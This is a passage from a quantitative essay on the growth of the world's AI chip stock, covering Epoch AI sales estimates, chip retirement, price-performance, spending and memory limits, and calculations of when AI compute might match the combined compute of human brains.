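By AI Impacts' figures, the world's total hardware grew by at most 25 percent a year between 2007 and 2015. If none is retired, a stock growing at that rate is one-fifth new at the end of each year, and a stock that triples in a year is two-thirds new. Retirement matters much more when growth is slow. If 30 percent of the old hardware is retired each year, the new share more than doubles at 25 percent growth, from 20 to 44 percent, but rises by only 10 points when the stock triples.

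A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose from about 400,000 H100e to 1.7 million during 2025, so at least 76 percent of the computing power it had at the end of the year was new to OpenAI.

### Growth since 2022

The next table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of AI chip sales, using Voronoi's figure for the last quarter of 2025. It does not subtract chips that have been retired.

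| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Total sold by year-end (million H100e) | Growth of additions | Growth of total | Share of total under a year old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 | | | |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.6-fold | 5.6-fold | 82% |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.1-fold | 4.4-fold | 77% |
| 2025 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 2.7-fold | 3.1-fold | 67% |

The last row agrees with Epoch AI's summary of 2025, in which the stock tripled and additions grew 2.7-fold. The total is slightly too high because the January 2026 estimates assumed that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Amazon has since disclosed that it had about 1.4 million. Correcting this lowers the total to about 20.5 million but hardly changes the growth rates.

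The earlier rows exaggerate growth because the data start in 2022, so the base for 2023 leaves out older chips that were still running. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia but includes its older chips, puts the stock at about 0.86 million H100e at the end of 2022, three times the table's figure for all designers. From that base, the stock would have grown about 2.5-fold in 2023.

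The 2024 row has a similar problem, because the data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from that year. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect, since it estimates that they accounted for less than 10 percent of production at the start of 2024. But in its quarterly table, they supply 25 percent of the first quarter's computing power. For Nvidia and Google alone, additions grew about 3.1-fold in 2024.

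Epoch AI's best-known growth figure is 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), which implies a doubling every seven months. The researchers fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so it measures growth in the capacity added, although Epoch AI describes it as growth in total computing capacity. It also averages the roughly sixfold growth that Epoch AI found for 2023, when Nvidia sold H100s to meet the demand that followed ChatGPT, with the 2.5-fold yearly growth since.

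Compared with the longer record, 2023 was the unusual year, and the recent rate looks less like a slump. Nvidia's installed computing power, excluding failed chips, grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to the end of 2024. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

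### Why the stock can outgrow its additions

In 2025 the stock tripled although additions grew only 2.7-fold. The two rates are linked. If additions grow by some factor, and last year's additions made up a known share of last year's stock, then, ignoring retirement:

growth factor of stock = 1 + growth factor of additions × last year's new share

For 2025 this gives 1 + 2.7 × 0.77, or about 3.1. The stock grew faster than additions because its hardware was unusually new at the start of the year, after the surge of 2023 and 2024.

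By the same formula, if additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock should grow by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × 0.67, or about 2.7. If additions kept growing at that rate, the stock's growth would slow to about 2.6-fold the next year and then settle at 2.5-fold. The 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 fits this pattern, though both numbers come from the same sales data.

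If additions grow steadily for many years, the stock comes to grow at the same rate. When the growth rate of additions changes, the stock's growth rate changes with a delay. If additions in 2026 had only matched those of 2025, the stock would still have grown by 67 percent.

### Three million H100s and three totals

Adding 3 million H100s to three different totals is an easy way to test the claim that a few million new accelerators barely change the world total.

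| Total | Size | What 3 million H100s supply | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million H100e | 3 million H100e | 15% |
| All GPUs in early 2023, in FP32 | 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 5% |
| 8.2 billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, against 16-bit chip speed | 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 0.04% |

A 15 percent increase is large by the standards of most industries, so the claim fails for AI chips. The second total rises by 5 percent at AI Impacts' best guess, 14 percent at the low end of its range, and 2.6 percent at the high end. Today's figure would be lower, because people have bought many GPUs since early 2023.

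The second test works only if the H100s' speed and the total are both measured in FP32, where an H100 performs 67 teraFLOP/s. Dividing the H100s' 16-bit speed by the FP32 total would give an increase of about 75 percent, which is fifteen times too high.

The claim holds by a wide margin for human brains at the working value. The 3 million H100s add 3.7 percent to the brains' total at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, and 0.0004 percent at 10^17.

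Three million H100e is also a small number by now. It is between the totals added in 2023 and 2024. Companies sell that much in about a month at the rate estimated for the third quarter of 2026, which is 8.9 million H100e per quarter.

A whole year's sales are a fairer test of "one year's new hardware". In the year to September 2026, the total sold rose from about 16.5 million to 40 million H100e, so the roughly 24 million added make up 59 percent of the new total. That addition equals 0.3 percent of the capacity of all human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, and 29 percent at 10^13. An addition of 29 percent would more than barely move the total, so even when the total includes brains, the claim holds only if the figure per brain is near the working value or above it.

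### Why counting chips misleads

The claim usually refers to the number of chips, not their computing power. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the quarter before, but their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e. The average chip's computing power rose from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. Broadcom began shipping a newer model, the TPU 8i, that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

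Over a longer period, computing power outgrew the number of chips by much more. Google's supply in the first quarter of 2024 was about 500,000 TPUs, equal to 121,000 H100e in total. Most were v5e chips, each worth a fifth of an H100. By the third quarter of 2026, the number of chips had risen 1.6-fold and their computing power about 16-fold.

The whole market shows the same effect as Google, though it is less extreme. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, quarterly sales of AI chips rose by 55 percent, from 1.7 million to 2.7 million. The computing power in those sales rose 4.2-fold, mostly because the average chip became more powerful.

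The same number of new chips can therefore add a lot to the total or very little, depending on their speed. Three million chips with the average speed of Broadcom's recent shipments would raise the end-2025 total by 38 percent, while three million of Nvidia's slowed-down H20s would raise it by 2 percent.

### How quickly hardware goes out of use

Chips leave the stock when they break or when their owners decide they are no longer worth running. Data on breakage come mainly from two sources. Researchers followed the 18,688 GPUs of the Titan supercomputer for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 language model on 16,384 H100s, or one failure per GPU every nine years.

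Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds on hardware lifespan, because some failures can be repaired. To estimate Nvidia's installed computing power, it assumed an average life of five years, roughly midway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale, and then repeated the calculation with three and nine years. The total at the end of 2024 was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision with a three-year life and 4 × 10^21 with a nine-year life. It grew 2.3-fold a year in both cases.

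Epoch AI estimates that about 7 percent of capacity, and perhaps as much as 27 percent, is lost to failures. That would leave 37 million of the 40 million H100e sold by September 2026, or 29 million at the higher estimate.

Other evidence suggests that many chips last longer than three years. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, points to Summit, a supercomputer with more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s that ran from 2018 to 2024. He found no sign that its operators had to buy a second set. This evidence is weak because a laboratory might not announce such purchases, though replacing most of the chips in a famous machine would be hard to hide. Summit's workload may also have strained its chips less than AI training does.

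Chips can become unprofitable long before they break. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains how this happens in a data center that cannot get more electricity. Each new generation does more computing per watt, so an old chip uses power that would produce more computing in a new one. Even a working chip is worth almost nothing once its output sells for less than the cost of its electricity and cooling.

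This kind of retirement also reduces the gain from new chips. A megawatt can power 2,500 A100s (Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100), which together provide about 790 H100e. The same megawatt can power about 710 B300s, which provide 1,800 H100e. If a data center replaces the A100s with B300s, its number of chips falls by more than two-thirds. It adds 1,800 H100e of new hardware, but its total computing power rises by only about 1,000 H100e.

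People disagree about how soon owners will do this. SpaceDaily reported in December 2025 that critics, including the investor Michael Burry, put the realistic life of an AI chip at two or three years, while Nvidia defended four to six. The dispute is mainly about company profits, because a shorter life means writing off the cost of a chip sooner. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rents had risen by about 30 percent in the first months of the year. That favours Nvidia's side for now, because higher rents make it worth keeping old chips running.

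The dispute over how long AI chips last has little effect so far on the size of the stock. If every chip had stopped working two years after its sale, those sold in 2022 and 2023 would have been gone by the end of 2025. Those chips make up 1.6 million H100e out of 21 million, or 7 percent. With a three-year life, the loss would have been about 1 percent.

Old chips provide a shrinking share of computing power mainly because newer ones outnumber and outperform them. Nvidia's Volta chips, the generation of the V100, provided 96 percent of the company's installed computing power at the end of 2019 and 2 percent at the end of 2024. By Epoch AI's assumptions, about three-quarters of the Volta capacity was still working then.

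### What would happen if sales stopped growing

With constant additions, the stock stops growing once retirements equal additions:

retirement rate × stock = additions

The stock at that point equals the additions divided by the retirement rate. If a fifth of the stock goes out of use each year, the average chip serves for five years, so the same result is:

final stock = yearly additions × service life in years

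Even if every chip has the same service life, the share of the stock that retires each year depends on how fast additions grow. If chips last exactly five years and additions triple each year, less than 1 percent of the stock retires in a year, because hardly any of it is old enough. If additions grow by 25 percent a year, the rate is about 12 percent, and with constant additions it is 20 percent. Retirement rates measured during a boom will therefore be too low for a period of flat sales.

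The table below starts from the 40 million H100e sold by September 2026. It assumes that yearly sales then stay at 36 million H100e, about four times the estimated sales of the latest quarter, and that every chip lasts five years.

| Year to September | Stock (million H100e) | Growth in the year | Share under a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | | 59% |
| 2027 | 76 | 90% | 47% |
| 2028 | 111 | 46% | 32% |
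| 2029 | 143 | 29% | 25% |
| 2030 | 168 | 17% | 21% |
| 2031 | 180 | 7% | 20% |
| 2032 | 180 | 0% | 20% |

Even if sales stayed at 36 million H100e a year, the stock would grow 4.5-fold in five years, to 180 million H100e. At the working value, that would equal 180 million brains at 16-bit precision, about 2 percent of the number of people alive in 2026. New chips would make up a smaller share of the stock each year until the share reached one-fifth, when each year's sales would only replace the chips that wore out.

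If annual sales stayed constant, the total stock would depend heavily on how long chips last, which is disputed. It would level off at 72 million H100e if they lasted two years and at 216 million if they lasted six. Constant spending would instead buy more computing power each year as prices fall.

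## Falling prices, rising spending and the time to parity

The computing capacity added in a year equals spending on hardware multiplied by price-performance, the number of FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. If spending and price-performance both keep growing, total capacity will eventually reach parity, the point at which there are as many brain-equivalents of computing as people alive.

### Moore's law and price-performance

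Under Moore's law, the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. The law does not determine the chip's price or how many operations a given number of transistors can perform, although people often use the term to mean that computing gets cheaper.

Nvidia's data-center chips have become more expensive, while the computation they perform has become cheaper. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI, but the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. Since it costs about six times as much, it is about 100 times as fast. Doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors by only eight in that time. Much of the remaining gain came from circuits designed for AI and from calculating with numbers that have fewer bits.

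Progress looks slower when the number format stays the same. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that chips' speed on 16-bit numbers, regardless of price, has grown by 36 percent a year, with further gains from tensor cores and special number formats. Speed per dollar has improved by about 30 percent a year, according to Rahman (2024) in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. An older Epoch AI comparison of GPU trends includes a doubling time as long as 4.4 years, or about 17 percent a year.

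These differences become large over a decade:

| Yearly gain in price-performance | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 4.4 years | 5-fold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| 41% | 2 years | 32-fold |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold |

If price-performance doubled every two years, as transistor counts do in Moore's law, the ten-year gain would be more than twice what the 30 percent trend gives.

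The newest estimate, in the last row, puts the growth in performance per dollar at 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI took the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter since the start of 2023, divided it by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars, and fitted a trend to the results. Three years is a short record, and the result depends on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year.

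The cost of training language models gives a rough check on the 30 percent figure. Since 2020, the computation used to train the largest models has grown fivefold a year while training costs have grown 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Dividing the first by the second gives a gain of about 43 percent a year in computation per dollar. So 30 percent may be too low for AI chips in recent years, though it is closer to the longer-term trend.

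### Splitting the growth of 2025

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, Epoch AI reports. If chips also become 30 percent more cost-effective, additions should grow by:

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

In 2025 they grew 2.7-fold, but spending was not the reason. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's price-performance data add up to $120 billion of AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a rise of 63 percent. Chip spending rose no faster than companies' total capital spending, which suggests that they did not move money from buildings to chips. The two figures cover somewhat different buyers, so they could hide a small shift.

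Price-performance rose much more than usual. Epoch AI finds that chips bought in 2025 delivered 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. But multiplying this 1.91-fold gain by 1.63 gives 3.1, which is now too high.

The number format explains the mismatch. Epoch AI's price-performance measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, and it appears to use the 4-bit speed for Nvidia's GB300, the rack version of the B300. The GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the older GB200 on 4-bit numbers, but the two are equally fast on 8-bit numbers, which are the basis for H100e. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed lowers the 2025 improvement from 91 to 68 percent, and 1.63 × 1.68 gives the 2.7-fold growth in H100e.

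Most of the 68 percent came from the timing of the switch between chip generations. The H100 and H200 took 64 percent of chip spending in 2024, and their price fell slowly, so the average dollar bought little more computing capacity than before. In 2025 their share dropped to 10 percent, while the share of the GB200 and GB300 rose from 6 to 66 percent, so nearly all the gain from the new generation came in that one year. Over 2024 and 2025 together, the improvement at 8-bit precision averaged about 44 percent a year.

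Buyers also shifted some money to cheaper designs. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 rose from 2 to 7 percent of spending, and in 2025 they delivered four to six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Without these two chips, the improvement in 2025 would have been about 54 percent. Part of their advantage arises because Epoch AI counts what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers, whereas its prices for Nvidia chips include Nvidia's large profit margin. An outside customer renting a TPU would get less performance per dollar than Google does.

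A single year is therefore a poor guide to the trend. Additions have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and dividing that by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 68 percent a year, close to the cloud companies' rate. If price-performance growth falls back to its 30 percent trend, the same spending growth will make additions grow 2.2-fold a year.

Shorter number formats have made AI chips faster, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten them further. This matters less to a brain count that always uses 16-bit speeds, because such a count never included the gains from shorter formats.

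### Years to parity

The time to parity depends on how far the stock has to grow and how fast it grows each year:

years = log(people × FLOP/s per brain ÷ stock) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If each human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's 8.2 billion brains perform 205 times as many operations per second as the 40 million H100e sold by September 2026 do at 16-bit precision. If the stock of H100e grows 2.2-fold a year, it will match the brains in 6.8 years (log 205 ÷ log 2.2).

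The table uses three growth rates for the stock. The lowest, 1.3-fold, is the long-run trend in price-performance alone. The middle rate adds spending growth of 70 percent a year, and the highest is the recent growth rate of additions to the stock.

| FLOP/s per brain | H100e needed for parity | 1.3-fold growth | 2.2-fold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 82 million | 2.7 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |
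| 10^15 | 8.2 billion | 20 years | 6.8 years | 5.8 years |
| 10^18 | 8.2 trillion | 47 years | 16 years | 13 years |

In the middle row, parity comes in 2032 or 2033 if recent growth continues, and around 2047 if only price-performance improves, counting from September 2026. At 8-bit precision, parity comes 2.6 years sooner with 1.3-fold growth and about ten months sooner with the faster rates.

Faster growth also makes the date of parity depend less on the estimate of the brain's computing power. A tenfold higher figure per brain delays parity by 2.5 years at 2.5-fold annual growth, but by almost nine years at 1.3-fold growth. Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s changes today's capacity, measured in brains, by a factor of 10,000. It changes the date of parity by ten years if the boom lasts and by 35 years if it ends.

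These dates are calculated from assumed growth rates and are not forecasts, and some of them require implausible levels of spending. If AI investment starts at $1 trillion a year and grows by 70 percent annually, it would reach about $36 trillion a year, roughly a third of the world's present output, after 6.8 years, when parity arrives for brains of 10^15 FLOP/s. For brains of 10^18 FLOP/s, it would have to reach about $3,700 trillion a year, more than 30 times present world output. Parity at 10^13 FLOP/s requires only about $1.6 trillion a year, so that date does not depend on an economic transformation.

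The 20-year figure has a different flaw, because it assumes that the stock's growth drops to 1.3-fold a year immediately, whereas the growth of such a new stock would slow gradually. If chips last five years and companies added 36 million H100e in the first year, their latest annual pace, then 30 percent more each year, parity at 10^15 would take about 17 years. If additions instead grew 2.2-fold a year for two more years before slowing to 1.3-fold, parity would take about 14 years.

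### Money, memory and electricity

The growth rate for the next few years depends mainly on how long spending can keep rising. Epoch AI estimates that total investment in AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which is almost 1 percent of world output. About four more years of growth at 70 percent a year would bring it to 10 percent of present world output.

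In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. To cover the difference, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on their savings. They could do this for a while, but lenders and investors will want evidence that the data centers earn enough to pay them back.

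Growing demand gives companies a reason to keep spending. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing 3.4-fold a year. Use is growing about tenfold a year, measured in tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. Both figures are rough, and token counts can rise because models write longer answers, but chip sales also suggest that demand is growing. Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in the year to its third quarter of 2026, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the business might double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

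Longer forecasts mostly show slower growth. The research firm IDC expects investment in AI infrastructure to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion by 2029, according to *Weekly*, an issue of a chip industry newsletter. IDC evidently counts less spending than Epoch AI does, but its forecast also implies slower growth, at about 33 percent a year, less than half of the recent 70 percent. If chips improved by 30 percent a year, the computing capacity added each year would then grow 1.7-fold annually. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) converts OpenAI's spending projections into computing power, which grows at close to the company's past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

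Factory capacity also limits how much computing hardware companies can buy. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the arithmetic circuits, and advanced packaging, which joins the parts together. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both, but only about 12 percent of the supply of the most advanced logic chips. AI companies could therefore get more logic chips by outbidding phone and computer makers. But they already use nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so getting more of those requires new production lines.

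The memory shortage was severe by the end of 2025. A Micron executive, quoted by Epoch AI, called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Memory prices spiked in early 2026, and TrendForce (2026) reported in July that Nvidia was cutting the memory in its next systems to keep shipments on schedule. A count in FLOP/s doesn't reflect such cuts, because a chip with less memory has the same rated speed.

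Expensive memory also raises the price of each FLOP/s. Memory made up about 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips in late 2025, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Digital Today. A 50 percent rise in memory prices would therefore raise component costs by about 30 percent. For Nvidia's B200, that is about $2,000, a small part of the profit on each chip, so Nvidia could absorb the increase. Companies that sell chips at thinner margins would be less able to do so.

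Power demand has been growing in step with spending. Chips perform about 40 percent more computation per watt each year, and computation per dollar has improved at a similar rate. As a result, the power drawn by each dollar's worth of new chips has stayed roughly flat, according to Epoch AI. If spending on new chips rises by 70 percent, the power they need also rises by about 70 percent.

The data centers for today's 40 million H100e need about 50 gigawatts. Parity at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain would require 205 times as much computing power, which would need about 1,000 gigawatts if energy efficiency kept improving by 40 percent a year for 6.8 years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses a figure of about 1,280 gigawatts for the entire power capacity of the United States in 2025. Electricity is a weaker limit over the next two years, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years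 to build and companies have already started on many of those due by 2028.

### When spending stops rising

Spending on AI cannot outgrow the world economy forever. Once it levels off, the capacity added each year will grow only as fast as price-performance, and after a few years so will total capacity. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about the leading AI companies, whose computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can't raise that share much further, fourfold growth would require world investment in AI to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

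This argument assumes that chips would keep improving at the usual rate without rising sales, but they might not. Better chips come from research and new factories, which chip companies pay for largely out of revenue. AI chips already bring in a large share of the industry's revenue. If AI chip revenue stopped growing, research budgets would probably stop growing too, while each new generation of transistors would remain hard to develop. If price-performance then improved by only 15 percent a year, a 205-fold increase would take 38 years.

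The historical record weakens this objection. Price-performance improved by about 30 percent a year through the 2010s, when AI chips were a small business and sales of chips for phones, PCs and games funded most of the progress. Research also takes years to reach products, so the money spent during the boom should still be improving chips in the early 2030s. But the chip industry as a whole grew throughout the 2010s, so that decade is not evidence of what happens when the industry's revenue stays flat.

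Prices could also fall without any technical progress. If competition forced Nvidia to sell the B200 at its production cost, buyers would get about five times as much computing power for the same money, roughly equal to six years of 30 percent annual gains. The real gain would be smaller, because no company would sell without any margin and the saving applies only to the chip, not to the building or the power supply. It could also happen only once. But margins tend to shrink when demand is weak, so price-performance might improve unusually fast just after a boom ends.

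### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 Romeo Dean published a forecast of the world's AI computing power as part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He based it on factory output instead of spending. He expected computing power per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year and the total area of silicon produced to grow 1.65-fold, with memory and packaging limiting production. Together, these give about 2.2-fold growth a year, almost the same as 70 percent more spending on chips that are 30 percent better.

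The table compares his stock with the estimated number of H100e sold. The final estimate assumes that sales keep growing at their recent rate through December.

| End of year | Dean's stock (million H100e) | Estimated total sold (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20.5 |
| 2026 | 40 | 51 |
| 2027 | 100 | |

Dean's forecast has held up well but was somewhat too low. The total sold reached his figure for the end of 2026 about three months early, and at the recent growth rate it would pass 100 million around September 2027. If he meant chips in operation, and installation takes one quarter, his figure for the end of 2026 is almost exactly right.

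Two errors in Dean's forecast partly cancelled out. He started from a larger stock than Epoch AI's data show for 2024, perhaps because those data leave out older chips. He then expected additions to rise 2.2-fold in 2025, but they rose 2.7-fold. Applying his growth rate to Epoch AI's starting figure would have given a forecast of about 15 million for the end of 2025.

Dean's forecast was further off on money and electricity. Investment is running about a year ahead of the forecast, which put AI data-center spending at $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. The forecast also put AI data-center power at 29 gigawatts at the end of 2026, compared with roughly 46 gigawatts in Epoch AI's tracking this autumn. Dean assumed that a whole data center would need 700 watts per H100e by then, which is what an H100 uses without cooling, networking or other equipment.

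Dean also expected computing power to become more concentrated, with the leading company's supply growing 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI's supply grew faster in 2025, about 4.5-fold according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By the end of that year, OpenAI was using about 11 percent of the chips then running. Dean forecast that each of the largest two or three developers would have 15 to 20 percent by the end of 2027.

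Dean expects that after 2027 AI will have used up the spare capacity in the most advanced chip factories, so chip production will grow only about 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency still improved 1.35-fold a year, the capacity added each year would grow about 1.7-fold, the same rate IDC's spending forecast implies. If the total stock grew at that rate from 40 million H100e, it would reach parity in about ten years, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

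## Why equal operations do not mean equal work

A FLOP/s can be more useful on one chip than on another, even when the same company makes both, but a date for parity counts them equally. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic circuits, according to the think tank IFP, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 runs AI models faster because it has more memory and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, read at 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second, and the H200 with 141 gigabytes, read at 4.8 terabytes a second.

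### What the rating leaves out

*Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) describes AI hardware by its arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how many bytes it can read or write each second) and the delay when chips have to wait for one another. A count in FLOP/s includes only arithmetic speed.

Memory capacity determines how many chips a model needs. Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Stored in 4 bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least seven H100s. Those chips have to exchange partial results for every token the model writes, and slow links between them delay the whole group.

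Bandwidth matters because a chip can calculate far faster than it can read from memory. In the time an H100 takes to read one byte, it can do about 590 operations at 8-bit precision. When a model generates a token, it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates that the chip therefore has to work on about 295 tokens at once, usually for many different users, before arithmetic becomes the limit.

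Chips never reach their rated speed when serving users, as SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* notes. To estimate the shortfall, Epoch AI fitted a simple formula to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. In the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, with an added delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data, which the formula does not count separately.

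Assuming 16-bit precision and 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the 40 million H100e sold by September 2026 would supply 40 million brain-equivalents at their rated speed, but 26 million at 65 percent of that speed. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computing power, and it matters less than the limits of memory.

### A language model limited by bandwidth

Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s. The rack performs 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 4-bit precision and moves 576 terabytes a second to and from memory. A typical request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

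The model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so it can use each weight thousands of times after fetching it once. It writes the answer one token at a time, and the rack has to fetch weights again for each new token. Each token needs only about 32 billion of the trillion weights, but different tokens need different ones, so generating tokens for many users at once takes nearly all of them. The rack also has to read the data it has stored on each user's conversation, about 280 megabytes per user.

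With 200 users at once, and with everything running at its rated speed, the times are roughly:

| Stage | Moving data | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 200 prompts of 8,000 tokens | 1 millisecond | 200 milliseconds |
| Writing 200 answers of 1,000 tokens | 970 milliseconds | 60 milliseconds |

The two kinds of work can overlap, so the longer time in each row determines the speed. While the model writes, the arithmetic circuits are idle about 94 percent of the time. Doubling the rack's bandwidth would halve the wait for answers, but doubling its FLOP/s would not shorten it. Nvidia's next rack, the GB300, does 50 percent more 4-bit operations per second than the GB200 but has the same bandwidth, so it would write these answers no faster.

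Operators can use the idle circuits by processing one group's prompts while generating another group's answers. They can also add users, so that each fetch of the weights serves more people. Epoch AI calculates that arithmetic replaces memory reads as the limit at about 870 users per rack, after which more FLOP/s would help. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, this happens at about 130 users, because arithmetic grows faster than memory reads as texts get longer.

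### Rating chips by the agents they can run

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index as an alternative to the H100e. Inference means running a model after training. The index compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their FLOP/s. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI built the index because new chips can improve much more at inference than in FLOP/s.

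In November 2026 Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each unit of 8-bit computing power could therefore support, on average, about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. The older chips had not changed, so the whole improvement came from the new ones. If no chips were retired, the new chips added 3.6 times the previous year's agent capacity and 1.6 times its computing power, which means they supplied 2.25 times as much agent capacity per FLOP/s as the older chips.

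Faster memory alone probably does not explain this. A GB200's memory moves 8 terabytes a second, or 3.2 per H100e, which is slightly less than an H100's. But its rack connects 72 chips closely enough to work on one model together, and it can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which a count of 8-bit operations does not include. The GB300 also has 114 gigabytes of memory per H100e, compared with 80 on the H100.

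Tests on real machines also support this. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, each up to 200 steps long, and measures how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips served far more agents per chip and per megawatt than the older Hoppers, and full racks did better than smaller groups of chips. The comparison is not entirely even, because Nvidia tuned the software for its newest systems, while Artificial Analysis set up the older system itself.

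No index can suit every use. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the amount of arithmetic agents do for each byte they read or store varies greatly with the task and the model's design. A chip that is excellent for coding agents may therefore be only average for answering short questions.

### Dividing by an AI system instead of a brain

If the aim is to know how much work the world's chips could do, there is an alternative to estimating the brain. One can divide the hardware by what an actual AI system uses:

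number of AI systems = computing power ÷ computing power used by each system

*Counting AGIs*, an essay from November 2024, uses this formula to estimate how many copies of the first artificial general intelligence could run at once. It takes the computing power from the size of a training run, on the assumption that the company would use the same chips to run the finished model. One of the earlier estimates it reviews is by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who worked through the numbers for GPT-4:

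1. Training took about 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, so OpenAI's chips were performing about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
2. A model does about two operations per weight for each token. Davidson assumed 5 × 10^11 weights, which gives 10^12 operations per token.
3. The chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second.
4. If a person thinks at about 10 tokens a second, that is 300,000 copies of GPT-4 working at human speed.

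The third step makes the estimate too high, because it assumes that chips work as efficiently when writing text as they did in training, although writing is usually limited by memory. The first step can make the estimate too low, because it counts one company's training chips rather than the world's. *Counting AGIs* argues that rival companies and governments would keep the rest. But a company whose AI systems earned more than their chips cost would have good reason to rent as many more as it could find.

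By Davidson's figures, one copy of GPT-4 needs 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range for the brain. At that rate, the September 2026 computing stock could run 4 billion copies at 16-bit precision, the same as the highest 16-bit brain count. Yet GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs at any speed. The formula gives only the number of systems that can run, so their ability has to be established separately.

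The other estimates in the essay are larger because they are for future models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

### Half an H100-hour per hour of work

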